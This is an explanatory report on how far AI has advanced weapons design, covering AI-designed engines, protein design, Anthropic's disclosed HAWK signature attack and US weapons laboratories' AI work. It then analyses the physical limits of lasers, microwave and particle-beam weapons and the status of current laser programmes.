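The larger claims are the company's own. LEAP 71 told 3D Printing Industry that within a year it had tested kerosene engines of 1.5 to 7.5 kilonewtons, and it then fired two methane engines of 20 kilonewtons. Aspire Space (2026), a customer, announced in March 2026 that a manufacturer had finished a 200-kilonewton engine designed by Noyron, with a first firing planned for later that year. AEL's report establishes that a computer-generated engine ran, but not how much of the work people did or whether the engine is better than one an experienced team would have drawn. All these engines burn their fuel with liquid oxygen, which boils away unless kept very cold, so they would suit a launch rocket much better than an interceptor that has to wait in orbit for years.

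Designing things quickly is useful only if a fair share of the designs work, and protein design offers a rare measurement of that share. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that attach to chosen targets, with some help from specialised biology models. About 11% of the designs did so in laboratory tests, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). When OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it warned that good scores in a computer may not carry over to the real world.

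An 11% success rate is very useful when tests are cheap. If each design has an 11% chance of working, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. A laboratory can test 20 proteins in one experiment, but few governments could afford to build 20 prototypes of a megawatt laser or an orbital interceptor to find one good design. For those weapons, a high failure rate would be tolerable only if simulations became much more reliable at rejecting bad designs before anyone built them.

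### An attack on a signature scheme

Mathematical results need no prototype. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method of proving that a message or website comes from its apparent source. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for a better way to break HAWK.

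Several copies of the model worked together in an isolated computing environment with access to published research and mathematical software. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether this could be done. One copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible before another found a symmetry it could use.

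The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. Breaking a key in the smallest version is now expected to take about 2 to the power of 38 operations instead of 2 to the power of 64, or about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. Anthropic released a program that carries it out. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

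The model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used worldwide. This result was harder to check. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the method was correct. Checking can therefore take longer than discovery even when nobody has to build anything. The attack is still far too slow to use, and it does not break the full cipher.

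Of the published cases, the HAWK attack comes closest to the cyber capability that Mitre described to the Senate, but it was far from a decisive weapon. No system in service used HAWK, and Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, before publishing. A state that found a similar flaw in a scheme its rivals depended on, and kept it secret, would have something far more valuable. It would have no outside experts to check the attack, but it could test a practical attack on its own copies of the scheme.

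### What American weapons laboratories use AI for

OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where researchers would share it with colleagues at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads, announced that the models were running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers were then using Venado to study how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. A year into the partnership, Los Alamos reported that the laboratories were using the models more.

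The larger programme is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), and the signatories had either expressed interest or already had projects with the laboratories. Such memorandums show willingness to cooperate and are not necessarily weapons contracts.

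In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects, and the White House put federal commitments to the mission at $5 billion. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a project to halve the time it takes to develop nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Weapons are only part of the programme. Seven of its 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, by Sarah Scoles's count in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

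Several of the seven are defensive. The department wants AI to detect a nuclear or radiological attack by combining data from sensors and intelligence, to trace radioactive material to its source, and to spot signs in satellite images that such material is going missing. Others deal with the American stockpile. Researchers would use AI to search decades of records from nuclear tests, some handwritten or on film, and to schedule and steer experiments in which giant X-ray machines film imploding mock materials. AI would also help with safety planning at hazardous sites.

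One of the challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* bears directly on how fast a design becomes a weapon. The department plans an "enterprise twin" that would connect weapon designers' physics models with computer models of the factories, according to Power Magazine. Designers could then find out sooner whether a plant can make their design. When it asked companies for ideas in December 2025, NNSA (2025) listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among its aims. Another of the challenges concerns American superiority in space.

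Fearon argued that a brilliant design would still have to get through factories and committees, and the enterprise twin is an attempt to use AI on part of that problem. If it works, it could speed up weapons development more than a cleverer design would. So far, however, these are statements of intent, and they don't show that AI has shortened any schedule. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, sees the programme as the next step in a long history. He told Scoles that "AI is just another way of doing computers", and that people can apply computers to everything in weapons.

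### Whether AI has originated a weapon class

None of these cases shows an AI system inventing a new class of weapon, and the American laboratories' published aims do not include inventing one. The laboratories want to maintain, understand and more quickly replace nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Researchers also apply AI to chemicals, explosives and pathogens, where tools meant for medicine or safety could help someone do harm.

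Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from this, because a government that had used AI to find a new kind of weapon would have good reason to hide it. The statements from Los Alamos and the Department of Energy also don't show what laboratories in China or Russia have tried. The public record supports the narrower conclusion that AI has found new designs, including some that surprised experts, for devices whose purpose people had already chosen.

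Optimisers in particular would struggle to go further, because a search inside a simulator can combine known effects in new ways but cannot find an effect that the simulator leaves out. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in 1938 through experiments on real uranium. A simulation of uranium written in 1937 would not have included fission, so no search inside it would have produced an atomic bomb.

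Agents that work with laboratory equipment are not confined to a simulator. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten requirements for agents that work alongside physicists and describes six case studies of such agents, including designing devices, controlling hardware and identifying the physical model behind a set of data. An agent that runs real experiments could in principle come across an unexpected effect, as the chemists did in 1938. A person or a later system would still have to recognise that the effect was real and not an equipment fault, and then that it could be used in a weapon.

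## What limits lasers, microwaves and particle beams as weapons?

An AI system that designs a better laser still has to work within physical limits. Some come from laws of nature, such as the spreading of light as it travels, which no design can stop. Others come from engineering, such as how much electricity a laser wastes as heat, and engineers have been improving those for decades. Following a single shot from the power supply to the target shows where each limit applies.

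### Electricity and waste heat

A laser's efficiency is the share of its electrical power that comes out as light. At an assumed efficiency of 35%, a 100-kilowatt beam needs about 286 kilowatts of electricity, and the other 186 kilowatts turn into heat inside the weapon. Raising the efficiency to 50% would nearly halve the heat that the cooling system has to remove, to 100 kilowatts.

The laser has to get rid of its waste heat, because hot glass and hot mirrors change shape and spoil the beam. A five-second shot leaves about 930,000 joules of heat, enough to warm seven kilograms of water by 30°C. That is easy to manage for one shot, but a hundred in quick succession would need about three-quarters of a tonne of water, or chillers that remove the heat as fast as the laser makes it. An electric laser therefore needs enough cooling as well as enough power to keep firing, although power is usually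 described as the only limit.

Supplying enough electricity can also be hard. Many of the US Navy's most modern destroyers do not have enough spare power to run a 60-kilowatt laser, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025). At 35% efficiency, such a laser would draw about 171 kilowatts, roughly the output of a large car engine. A destroyer generates far more than that, but its radars and other equipment already use most of the supply.

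Cooling is much harder in space because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. A perfect radiator at 27°C gives off about 460 watts per square metre, so getting rid of 186 kilowatts continuously would take about 400 square metres, or one and a half tennis courts. Hotter radiators can be smaller, and a satellite that rarely fired could store the heat and release it slowly. *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons*, a US defence intelligence document, describes the first laser weapons on spacecraft as conceivable within 20 years. It adds that the main limit may be storing the energy for each shot and getting rid of the heat afterwards.

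### The mirror and the spot

A mirror focuses the laser light on the target, but even a perfect mirror cannot bring it to a point. Light is a wave, and a wave that leaves an opening of limited width spreads out. Physicists call this diffraction. The smallest spot that a round mirror can make has this diameter:

spot diameter = 2.44 × wavelength × range ÷ mirror diameter

The range is the distance to the target, and all four lengths must be in the same unit. Strictly, the formula gives the width of the first dark ring around the bright centre of the spot. About 84% of the light falls inside that ring, but the figures below assume all of it does, so they slightly overstate the laser's performance.

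Many modern high-energy lasers have a wavelength of about one micrometre, a millionth of a metre. With a mirror 30 centimetres across, the spot at 5 kilometres is 2.44 × 0.000001 × 5,000 ÷ 0.3 metres wide, or about 4 centimetres. At 1,000 kilometres the same laser makes a spot 8 metres wide. A mirror 10 metres across would reduce that to 24 centimetres.

The width of the beam's spot determines how much power reaches each square centimetre of the target, and therefore the dwell time, which is how long the beam must stay on the target. Suppose a target fails once each square centimetre of the spot has received 10,000 joules. Real targets vary widely, and this round number is chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

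| Mirror | Range | Spot diameter | Power per square centimetre from a 100-kilowatt beam | Time to deliver 10,000 joules per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 centimetres | 5 kilometres | 4 centimetres | 7,700 watts | 1.3 seconds |
| 30 centimetres | 1,000 kilometres | 8 metres | 0.19 watts | 14 hours |
| 10 metres | 1,000 kilometres | 24 centimetres | 210 watts | 47 seconds |

The middle row describes a beam about twice as strong as bright sunlight. It would never destroy anything sturdy, because the target would lose heat as fast as it gained it. The same laser could burn through something in about a second at 5 kilometres. The power on each square centimetre falls with the square of the range, so a target 200 times as far away receives a 40,000th as much. This is the main reason lasers are becoming practical against drones but are still far from practical against distant missiles.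 The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) puts the range of ship lasers at about one mile, and perhaps eventually a few miles.

A designer can reduce diffraction with a wider mirror or a shorter wavelength. The intensity at the target rises with the square of either change, so doubling the mirror's diameter raises it as much as quadrupling the laser's power. But a large mirror is heavy and has to turn quickly from one target to the next. The 1987 *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis) put the practical limit for a single steerable telescope at about 8 metres. Anything larger would have to combine several telescopes precisely enough to keep their light waves in step.

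Real beams make a wider spot than the formula predicts. Engineers describe a laser's beam quality by comparing its actual spot with the smallest one that diffraction allows. If the spot is twice as wide as that minimum, each square centimetre gets only a quarter of the power. Doubling a laser's power therefore makes a weaker weapon if the spot also becomes twice as wide. This happens easily, because a more powerful laser runs hotter and heat distorts the beam.

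The mirrors inside a laser weapon also have to survive the beam. Bloembergen and colleagues considered an extreme case, a gigawatt beam (a thousand megawatts) hitting a mirror of 100 square centimetres. A coating that absorbed one part in 10,000 of the light would still take in a kilowatt per square centimetre, so the mirror would need strong cooling. A 100-kilowatt beam would heat the same mirror 10,000 times less. Mirror heating is therefore manageable for today's weapons, but it increases with beam power.

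### Holding the beam on the target

The beam must also stay on the same spot. Holding a 24-centimetre spot steady at 1,000 kilometres means controlling the beam's direction to about a quarter of a microradian, roughly the angle a human hair spans at 300 metres. A missile's glowing exhaust is easy to find but is a poor aiming point. As Bloembergen and colleagues explained, the exhaust is far brighter than the missile, and the missile's position within it changes unpredictably with altitude, fuel and motor. The defender would probably need a second, weaker laser or a radar to find the missile's body.

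Light also takes time to travel. The light that reaches a laser from a target 1,000 kilometres away is 3.3 milliseconds old, and the beam takes another 3.3 milliseconds to get there. A missile crossing the line of sight at 7 kilometres per second moves 47 metres during the two delays, so the laser must aim that far ahead of where the missile appears to be. For a drone 5 kilometres away, the correction is a fraction of a centimetre.

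Dwell time also limits how many targets one laser can handle. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in 20 seconds. If the laser takes four seconds to disable a missile and three to move to the next, in that time it can stop only three of a group arriving together. More power shortens the dwell time, but not the time needed to turn the mirror and find a new aiming point.

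Defenders can also increase the time a laser must stay on a target to damage it. Sayler and colleagues list shielding, highly reflective surfaces and coatings that carry heat away as they burn off. A target can spin, which spreads the heat around its body. These measures work best against lasers in the kilowatt range, but they add weight and cost to the target.

### What the air does to the beam

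Air weakens a laser beam by absorbing some of the light and scattering some in other directions. These losses compound with distance. If hazy air removes 10% of the light in each kilometre, 59% is left after 5 kilometres but only 12% after 20. Water vapour causes much of the absorption, which is a particular problem at sea. It absorbs some wavelengths much less than others, so designers choose lasers that emit at the weakly absorbed ones. Very short wavelengths make a smaller spot, but air molecules scatter them strongly. Halving the wavelength makes this scattering 16 times as strong. Bloembergen and colleagues found that wavelengths from 0.4 to 1.0 micrometres were the best compromise for a powerful laser firing up through the atmosphere.

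Turbulence also limits lasers, because warm and cool pockets of air bend light by slightly different amounts, which is why stars twinkle. Over several kilometres, this distorts a laser's wavefront, so the beam no longer focuses cleanly. Adaptive optics can correct much of this. A sensor measures how the air has distorted light coming from the target or from a reference beam. A computer then reshapes a flexible mirror hundreds or thousands of times a second to give the outgoing beam the opposite distortion, which the air cancels on the way.

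Astronomers also use adaptive optics to sharpen images of stars, but correcting a weapon's beam is harder because the target moves and may not provide a steady reference light. At long range, the beam must also be aimed slightly ahead of where the target appears. By 1987, experimenters on a Hawaiian mountain had corrected low-power beams using a mirror bent by fewer than 100 small pistons, called actuators. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that a ground-based laser for missile defence would need more than 10,000. Adaptive optics also cannot restore light that the air has absorbed or scattered.

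The most awkward effect is thermal blooming, which gets worse as the laser's power rises. The beam heats the air it passes through, and the warm air expands and acts like a weak lens that spreads the beam. Past a certain point, turning up the laser puts less power on each square centimetre of the target, because the extra spreading outweighs the extra light. Wind reduces the effect by blowing fresh air into the beam. A target moving sideways also reduces it, because the beam sweeps through new air as it follows the target. A missile flying straight at the laser doesn't cause this sweep. Most tests have used targets moving sideways, according to Sayler and colleagues, so the results may overstate how well lasers would defend the ship or vehicle that carries them.

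Rain, fog and cloud can stop a laser, and the Congressional Research Service says that ship lasers are not all-weather weapons. The 1987 study estimated that five ground-based laser sites in the United States, far enough apart to have independent weather, would give a 99.7% chance of a clear sky over at least one, and that seven would raise it to 99.97%. Both figures imply that any one site would be clouded over about 31% of the time. A country could get around this limit by building extra lasers at distant sites, but a single ship cannot.

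A laser on a high-flying aircraft or a satellite avoids most of the weather. But an intense beam fired down from space can trigger reactions in the air that send light out of the focus. Bloembergen and colleagues calculated that very short, powerful pulses from space could not usefully attack anything below about 80 kilometres. Longer pulses could reach lower.

### Why microwaves spread more

The spot formula also applies to microwaves, which are the same kind of wave as light but much longer. A wavelength of 10 centimetres, close to that of a kitchen microwave oven, is 100,000 times that of the laser in the example. To make a 4-centimetre spot at 5 kilometres, a microwave weapon would need an antenna 30 kilometres across. A more practical 3-metre antenna produces a beam that is already about 80 metres wide at 1 kilometre.

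A steady 100 kilowatts spread evenly over that circle would give each square centimetre about a fiftieth of the power of bright sunlight. Microwave weapons meant for electronics therefore rely on very short pulses rather than on melting the target. A hundred joules released in a ten-millionth of a second is a gigawatt of power, which over the same circle produces an electric field of about 12,000 volts per metre. Wires and circuit boards act as accidental antennas, picking up some of this energy and feeding it to chips built for a few volts.

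The effect of a microwave pulse depends heavily on the target. Energy may enter through a radio antenna, an unshielded cable or a gap in the casing, and the amount depends on the length of the wires and the frequency of the pulse. Two drones that look identical may respond differently because their cables are placed differently. A metal enclosure that lets through a thousandth of the power reduces the field inside by a factor of about 32, which may be enough to protect the electronics. The Pentagon has been building databases of how lasers and microwaves affect various targets. Sayler and colleagues reported that the laser database already held data in mid-2024, while the microwave database was still under development.

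A wide microwave beam can hit a whole swarm at once, does not need precise aiming, and passes through fog and cloud much better than laser light. But it can also disable friendly electronics, so the user has to shield its own equipment or keep it out of the way. Doubling the range takes four times the power. The beam's intensity is also limited, because at roughly a million watts per square centimetre, air at ground level breaks down into a conducting gas that blocks the beam, although very short pulses can go somewhat higher. This limit matters mostly close to the antenna, where the beam is narrowest.

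### Why particle beams work badly on Earth

A particle beam is a stream of electrons, protons or atoms accelerated to nearly the speed of light. Its main advantage as a weapon is that the particles penetrate the target and deposit their energy inside, whereas a laser heats the surface. A thin reflective or burn-off coating therefore gives little protection against a particle beam.

The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of electrons and protons because they carry electric charge. The field is weak, about 50 millionths of a tesla, but an electron with an energy of 300 million electronvolts, typical of the proposals from the 1980s, would still follow a circle with a radius of about 20 kilometres. After one kilometre it would be 25 metres off a straight line, and it could never reach a target 1,000 kilometres away. The electrons also repel one another, which makes the beam spread.

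Researchers tried to guide the electron beam by firing a laser first. The laser knocks electrons off atoms along its path, leaving a channel of charged gas that holds the beam together and keeps it straight. By 1987, laboratory experiments had guided a beam this way for 95 metres, but Bloembergen and colleagues noted that a weapon against missiles might need more than 1,000 kilometres. The method also works only in a band of altitudes, because the beam becomes unstable in thick air and very thin air does not supply enough charged gas to guide it.

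The Earth's magnetic field does not bend a beam of neutral atoms, so the beam travels straight in a vacuum. Accelerators work only on charged particles, so the machine starts with hydrogen atoms that carry an extra electron and strips that electron off at the end. In air, collisions soon remove the atoms' remaining electrons and leave bare protons, which the field does bend. Bloembergen and colleagues put the lowest useful altitude at about 120 kilometres for beams of a few hundred million electronvolts. A neutral beam weapon would therefore work only in space, against targets in space, and better accelerators would not change that.

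Even there, according to the 1987 study, a beam would need a current of a tenth of an ampere for ten seconds, at a few hundred million electronvolts, to break a missile's structure. At 300 million electronvolts, the beam alone would carry about 30 megawatts. Accelerators of the time could reach that energy, but with only about a hundredth of the current. A critic, Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, replied that the beam didn't need to break the structure. He cited official estimates that about 10 joules per gram would destroy electronics, compared with the 100 joules per gram used in the study. That would shrink the gap considerably, but the attacker would find it harder to tell whether the target had been disabled.

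### Lasers against long-range missiles

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, has assessed lasers as a defence against long-range missiles three times in four decades. The first assessment followed President Reagan's speech of March 1983 calling on scientists to find a way to stop Soviet missiles before they landed. The study group included university physicists and staff from the weapons laboratories, and the government reviewed its report for secrets. The group concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. It thought that just finding out whether such weapons could work would take a decade or more of intensive research.

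| Type of laser | Achieved by 1987 | Needed for missile defence | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, burning hydrogen or deuterium with fluorine | Over 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts | About 20 times, after correction |
| Excimer, giving pulses of ultraviolet light | 10,000 joules per pulse | At least 100 million joules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron, drawing light from an electron beam, at 1 micrometre | Peak of about 1 megawatt | Peak of 100,000 to 1 million megawatts | 100,000 to 1 million times |

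The published summary understated the chemical laser's power, giving it as little more than 200 kilowatts. Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) debated this and nine other points in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*. Bloembergen and Patel, who had led the study, accepted the correction and blamed the error on changes in the secrecy rules during the review. But they added that the megawatt laser's design could not be scaled up much further, so engineers would have to start again with a different one. The correction cut the gap for the most advanced laser from a factor of 100 to 20 but did not narrow it for the others.

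The larger dispute was about how to build the system. The study assumed one laser on the ground, with an average power of a gigawatt, whose light would bounce off mirrors in orbit. Canavan preferred many smaller lasers in orbit, each with about 4 megawatts and a 4-metre mirror, and said the study had overstated the power by a factor of 50 or more. Bloembergen and Patel replied that the two figures described different systems. Fifty ground lasers would need the same total power as one large one, and cloud would require five to seven lasers for every one in use. They also thought that satellites orbiting low enough to make small lasers effective would be too easy to destroy. Canavan was right that a smaller laser can do the job from closer range, but his plan depends on putting many lasers in orbit and on their surviving attack.

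They also disagreed about how many warheads a shielded missile could carry. Bloembergen and Patel calculated that a large Soviet missile with about three tonnes of shielding, or one gram per square centimetre, could still carry 60 to 70% of its warheads. Canavan assumed a shield twice as thick and got 30 to 50%. On either figure, the attacker could make the defender's lasers inadequate by giving up a known share of its warheads for shielding, a far simpler technology than the lasers.

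The second assessment, in 2003, examined a real project, the Airborne Laser, which the Pentagon was building to fit in a large aircraft. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, assumed the laser would meet its published goals of 3 megawatts, a beam 1.2 metres wide at the aircraft, and up to 20 seconds on the target. It could then disable a liquid-fuelled missile from about 600 kilometres while the missile's engines were still burning. Against a solid-fuelled missile the range fell to about 300 kilometres, too short to be useful in any case they studied. The casing of a solid-fuelled missile is also its combustion chamber, so it is built to withstand great heat and takes about eight times as much energy per square centimetre to break.

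These ranges also suggest that a laser eight times as powerful would only have doubled the range, since an eightfold difference in the energy required only halved it. Kleppner and colleagues likewise found the range fairly insensitive to power. In the full study, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, Barton, Falcone and colleagues (2004) found that a range of 600 kilometres would cover liquid-fuelled missiles from North Korea, but not from Iran unless the aircraft could fly over the Caspian Sea or Turkmenistan. They left out lasers in orbit because the technology would not be ready within 10 to 15 years.

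That forecast has held up. The third assessment, published in 2022 and revised in 2025, repeated the 3-megawatt requirement and cited Pentagon officials who said current lasers were very far from meeting it. The American Physical Society reported widespread agreement that, within another 15 years, no laser on an aircraft, drone or satellite could stop a long-range missile during its boost phase. Even for ship lasers meant for far easier targets than missiles, it estimated a cost of about $100 million for a 60-kilowatt laser when bought in small numbers, and up to $200 million for a 250-kilowatt one.

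The best reply to this pessimism is that lasers have changed since 1987, when nobody had shown how to keep a large number of laser modules in step at high power. Engineers now build weapons from fibre lasers, which amplify light inside long, thin strands of glass. A thin strand sheds heat well and keeps the beam quality high, but it can carry only a few kilowatts before effects in the glass degrade the beam. Engineers get around this limit by combining the beams from many fibres. In one method, each fibre produces a slightly different colour, and a ruled surface called a grating merges the colours into one beam, like a prism in reverse. In another, all the fibres produce the same colour and electronics keep their waves in step.

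The Navy's first operational laser had a reported power of 30 kilowatts in 2014. By 2022 the Pentagon considered about 150 kilowatts feasible, and it planned to reach 500 kilowatts in 2025 and a megawatt in 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy wants lasers of 300 or 600 kilowatts on a class of battleship that it would start buying in the early 2030s. The chemical laser of 1987 was more powerful than most of these, but it had to carry reactive gases and its wavelength was several times as long. Light with a shorter wavelength can be focused on a smaller spot. With the same mirror and perfect beams, 150 kilowatts at 1 micrometre can therefore put as much power on each square centimetre as about 2.2 megawatts from a deuterium fluoride laser at 3.8 micrometres.

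Canavan's benchmark for missile defence in 1987 was a 20-megawatt chemical laser at 2.7 micrometres with a 10-metre mirror. By the same arithmetic, a 1-micrometre laser with the same mirror would need about 2.7 megawatts to match it. That is 18 times the 150 kilowatts of 2022, and between four and five times the larger of the planned ship lasers, so the power needed no longer looks impossible. The mirror may be the harder part. The largest telescope mirror in space, on the James Webb Space Telescope, is 6.5 metres across, and the telescope turns far too slowly to follow a missile. A laser satellite would need a larger mirror that could swing to a new target within seconds. At 35% efficiency, it would also have to deal with about 5 megawatts of waste heat whenever it fired.

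## How do today's laser and microwave programmes stand?

Nobody was close to fielding a multi-megawatt laser in December 2026. The lasers American soldiers were using against drones had an output of about 20 kilowatts. Companies had built more powerful ones, up to 300 kilowatts, but only as prototypes. Some of the power figures in the table come from press reports, because several governments keep the real figures secret.

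| Country | System | Power | Intended targets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | P-HEL and AMP-HEL | 20 kilowatts | Small drones | Prototypes in operational use, the first since 2022 |
| United States | E-HEL | 30 kilowatts | Drones | 26 on order; first ready in early 2028 at best |
| United States | Stryker laser (DE M-SHORAD) | 50 kilowatts | Drones, aircraft, rockets, shells | Abandoned in 2025 |
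| United States | HELIOS | 60 kilowatts | Drones | One, on a destroyer; has hit drones in tests |
| United States | Valkyrie (IFPC-HEL) | 300 kilowatts | Cruise missiles, drones, rockets, shells | One prototype, which will not go to army units |
| United States | Joint Laser Weapon System | 150, later 300 to 500 kilowatts | Cruise missiles, drones | In development; demonstration planned for 2028 |
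| United States | Leonidas (microwave) | Not published | Swarms of small drones | Six army prototypes; no more planned |
| Israel | Iron Beam | 100 to 150 kilowatts, reportedly | Rockets, mortar rounds, drones | One delivered; not yet operational in August 2026 |
| Britain | DragonFire | About 50 kilowatts, reportedly | Drones | Tested; first warship due in 2027 |
| China | LY-1 and several mobile lasers | Mostly not published | Drones | LY-1 shown in a 2025 parade; other models exported |
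| Ukraine | Unnamed laser | Not published | Fast drones | One reported success |

Hardly any of these weapons have been fielded, if "fielded" means that ordinary units have them for regular use. The best American candidate is a 3-kilowatt laser on an armoured truck, which the Air Force uses to clear unexploded bombs from runways, not to shoot at aircraft. The newsletter Laser Wars reports that the system's maker has a contract for 29.

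### The US Army's drone lasers

The Army first wanted a laser that could travel with its troops. In 2019 it began a project to put a 50-kilowatt laser on the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, with batteries to power the beam and diesel generators to recharge them. Raytheon won a $123 million development contract in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and in February 2024 the Army sent four prototypes to the Middle East.

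The soldiers were not impressed. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, told senators that May that results in the field were very different from those in the laboratory and on test ranges. He blamed the heat, the amount of electronics, and the wear and tear on a constantly moving vehicle. Breaking Defense's *Army soldiers not impressed with Strykers outfitted with 50-kilowatt lasers* also quotes General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, who said that burning through a quarter-inch steel plate takes about 4 kilowatts per square centimetre and asked whether a 50-kilowatt laser could deliver that at 10 kilometres. Even in perfectly clear air, a laser of that power with a perfect 30-centimetre mirror and a wavelength of one micrometre would deliver only about 1 kilowatt per square centimetre at that distance. The target would have to be within about 5 kilometres to receive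 4 kilowatts per square centimetre.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that the Army had found the laser "not mature enough" to hand over to a regular programme office. GAO put the delay at about two years. The Army then abandoned the vehicle. It disarmed the first four prototypes in June 2025 and gave one to a training centre, according to *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E.

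The 20-kilowatt lasers were easier to operate because many of them stayed in one place. Bush told the same senators that lasers of this size were "proving successful" at some fixed sites. The best-documented American success came on August 25, 2026, when troops on the Mexican border used a vehicle-mounted version, AMP-HEL, against three drones they believed belonged to drug cartels. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the laser stopped all three. The general in charge spoke of "hostile surveillance", so these were probably small scouting drones, which are much easier targets than a swarm of attack drones.

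Six months earlier, in February, the same laser's first acknowledged kill on the border was a friendly drone, according to Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth*. Two incidents with counter-drone lasers that month temporarily closed airspace over Texas, and the military and the Federal Aviation Administration hurried to run a joint test in March, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026). A beam that misses its target keeps going, so it poses a greater risk near an airport than on a test range.

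After its experience with the Stryker, the Army chose a less powerful design for its next laser, the 30-kilowatt E-HEL, which is a separate module that can move from one vehicle to another. *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons* (Trevithick, 2026) describes this as central to the Army's plan for getting lasers to more units. In September 2026 the company AV won a $464.8 million contract to supply 26 of the lasers over five years. Laser Wars calls E-HEL the US military's first formal directed-energy programme of record, meaning one with settled requirements and its own place in the budget. E-HEL could finish testing and be ready to use by early 2028, according to *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* (Bernstein, 2026).

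The Army requires E-HEL to be able to fire 30 one-second shots in a minute when there are many targets, six nine-second shots when there are few, or three 17-second shots at hard targets. It must also run at full power for a whole minute, after which it may take up to four minutes to recharge. If each drone takes nine seconds and the laser needs the full recharge, it can stop six drones in the first minute and none in the next four. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 12 kilometres during that pause, which is probably more than the laser's range. A base would need five lasers, taking turns, to have one ready to fire at every moment. Over a day, a laser's magazine is nearly "infinite", as defence officials often describe it, but a large raid may last only a few minutes.

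### Larger lasers for cruise missiles

Cruise missiles are harder to stop than drones. They fly at hundreds of miles an hour, and many have hardened noses and reinforced casings, so a laser has to stay on the target for several seconds. The Army's main attempt to stop them with a laser was Valkyrie, a 300-kilowatt weapon from Lockheed Martin. The Army ordered two prototypes in July 2023 and later cut the order to one. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) System* (2026) reports that the prototype will not go to army units and will instead inform a later programme. Officials had already told GAO that fitting the laser's parts together was more complex than they expected. The Army had also planned to cut about $4.8 billion from its future spending on the laser, citing "changing priorities", according to an earlier Congressional Research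 Service paper.

The later programme is the Joint Laser Weapon System, part of Golden Dome. On July 9, 2026 the Pentagon announced contracts with Lockheed Martin and the laser maker nLight. The contracts are worth $86 million at first and could grow to $847 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon taps Lockheed and nLight for missile-zapping laser* (2026). They call for two prototypes in containers that could be installed on land or on a ship. One starts at 150 kilowatts and should grow to between 300 and 500 kilowatts. The other is a 500-kilowatt weapon built around a laser from a separate Pentagon project.

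The Pentagon says that "robust cruise missile defense" needs 300 to 500 kilowatts, so the first version will fall short of that standard. Laser Wars' *US Military Awards Joint Laser Weapon System Contracts* calls the usefulness of lasers against cruise missiles an "open question", which seems fair because no government has published test results that would settle it.

The Navy's HELIOS laser suggests how long the remaining work may take. The Navy installed the 60-kilowatt weapon on the destroyer USS *Preble* in 2022. In mid-2025 it was running at a third of its intended power, according to Laser Wars' *The US Military’s Laser Weapon Wake-Up Call*. Reports that the Navy had begun testing it at full power and had hit drones with it came only in 2026. By then, the Navy's 2027 budget request contained little for HELIOS beyond upkeep.

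### The White Sands tests of June 2026

On June 23, 2026, the Pentagon fired several laser and microwave weapons for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to Laser Wars, they included lasers of 20, 50 and 300 kilowatts and two microwave weapons. Hegseth said that the test "dynamically defeated every threat" and that he had watched the weapons stop drones and cruise missiles "dead in their tracks".

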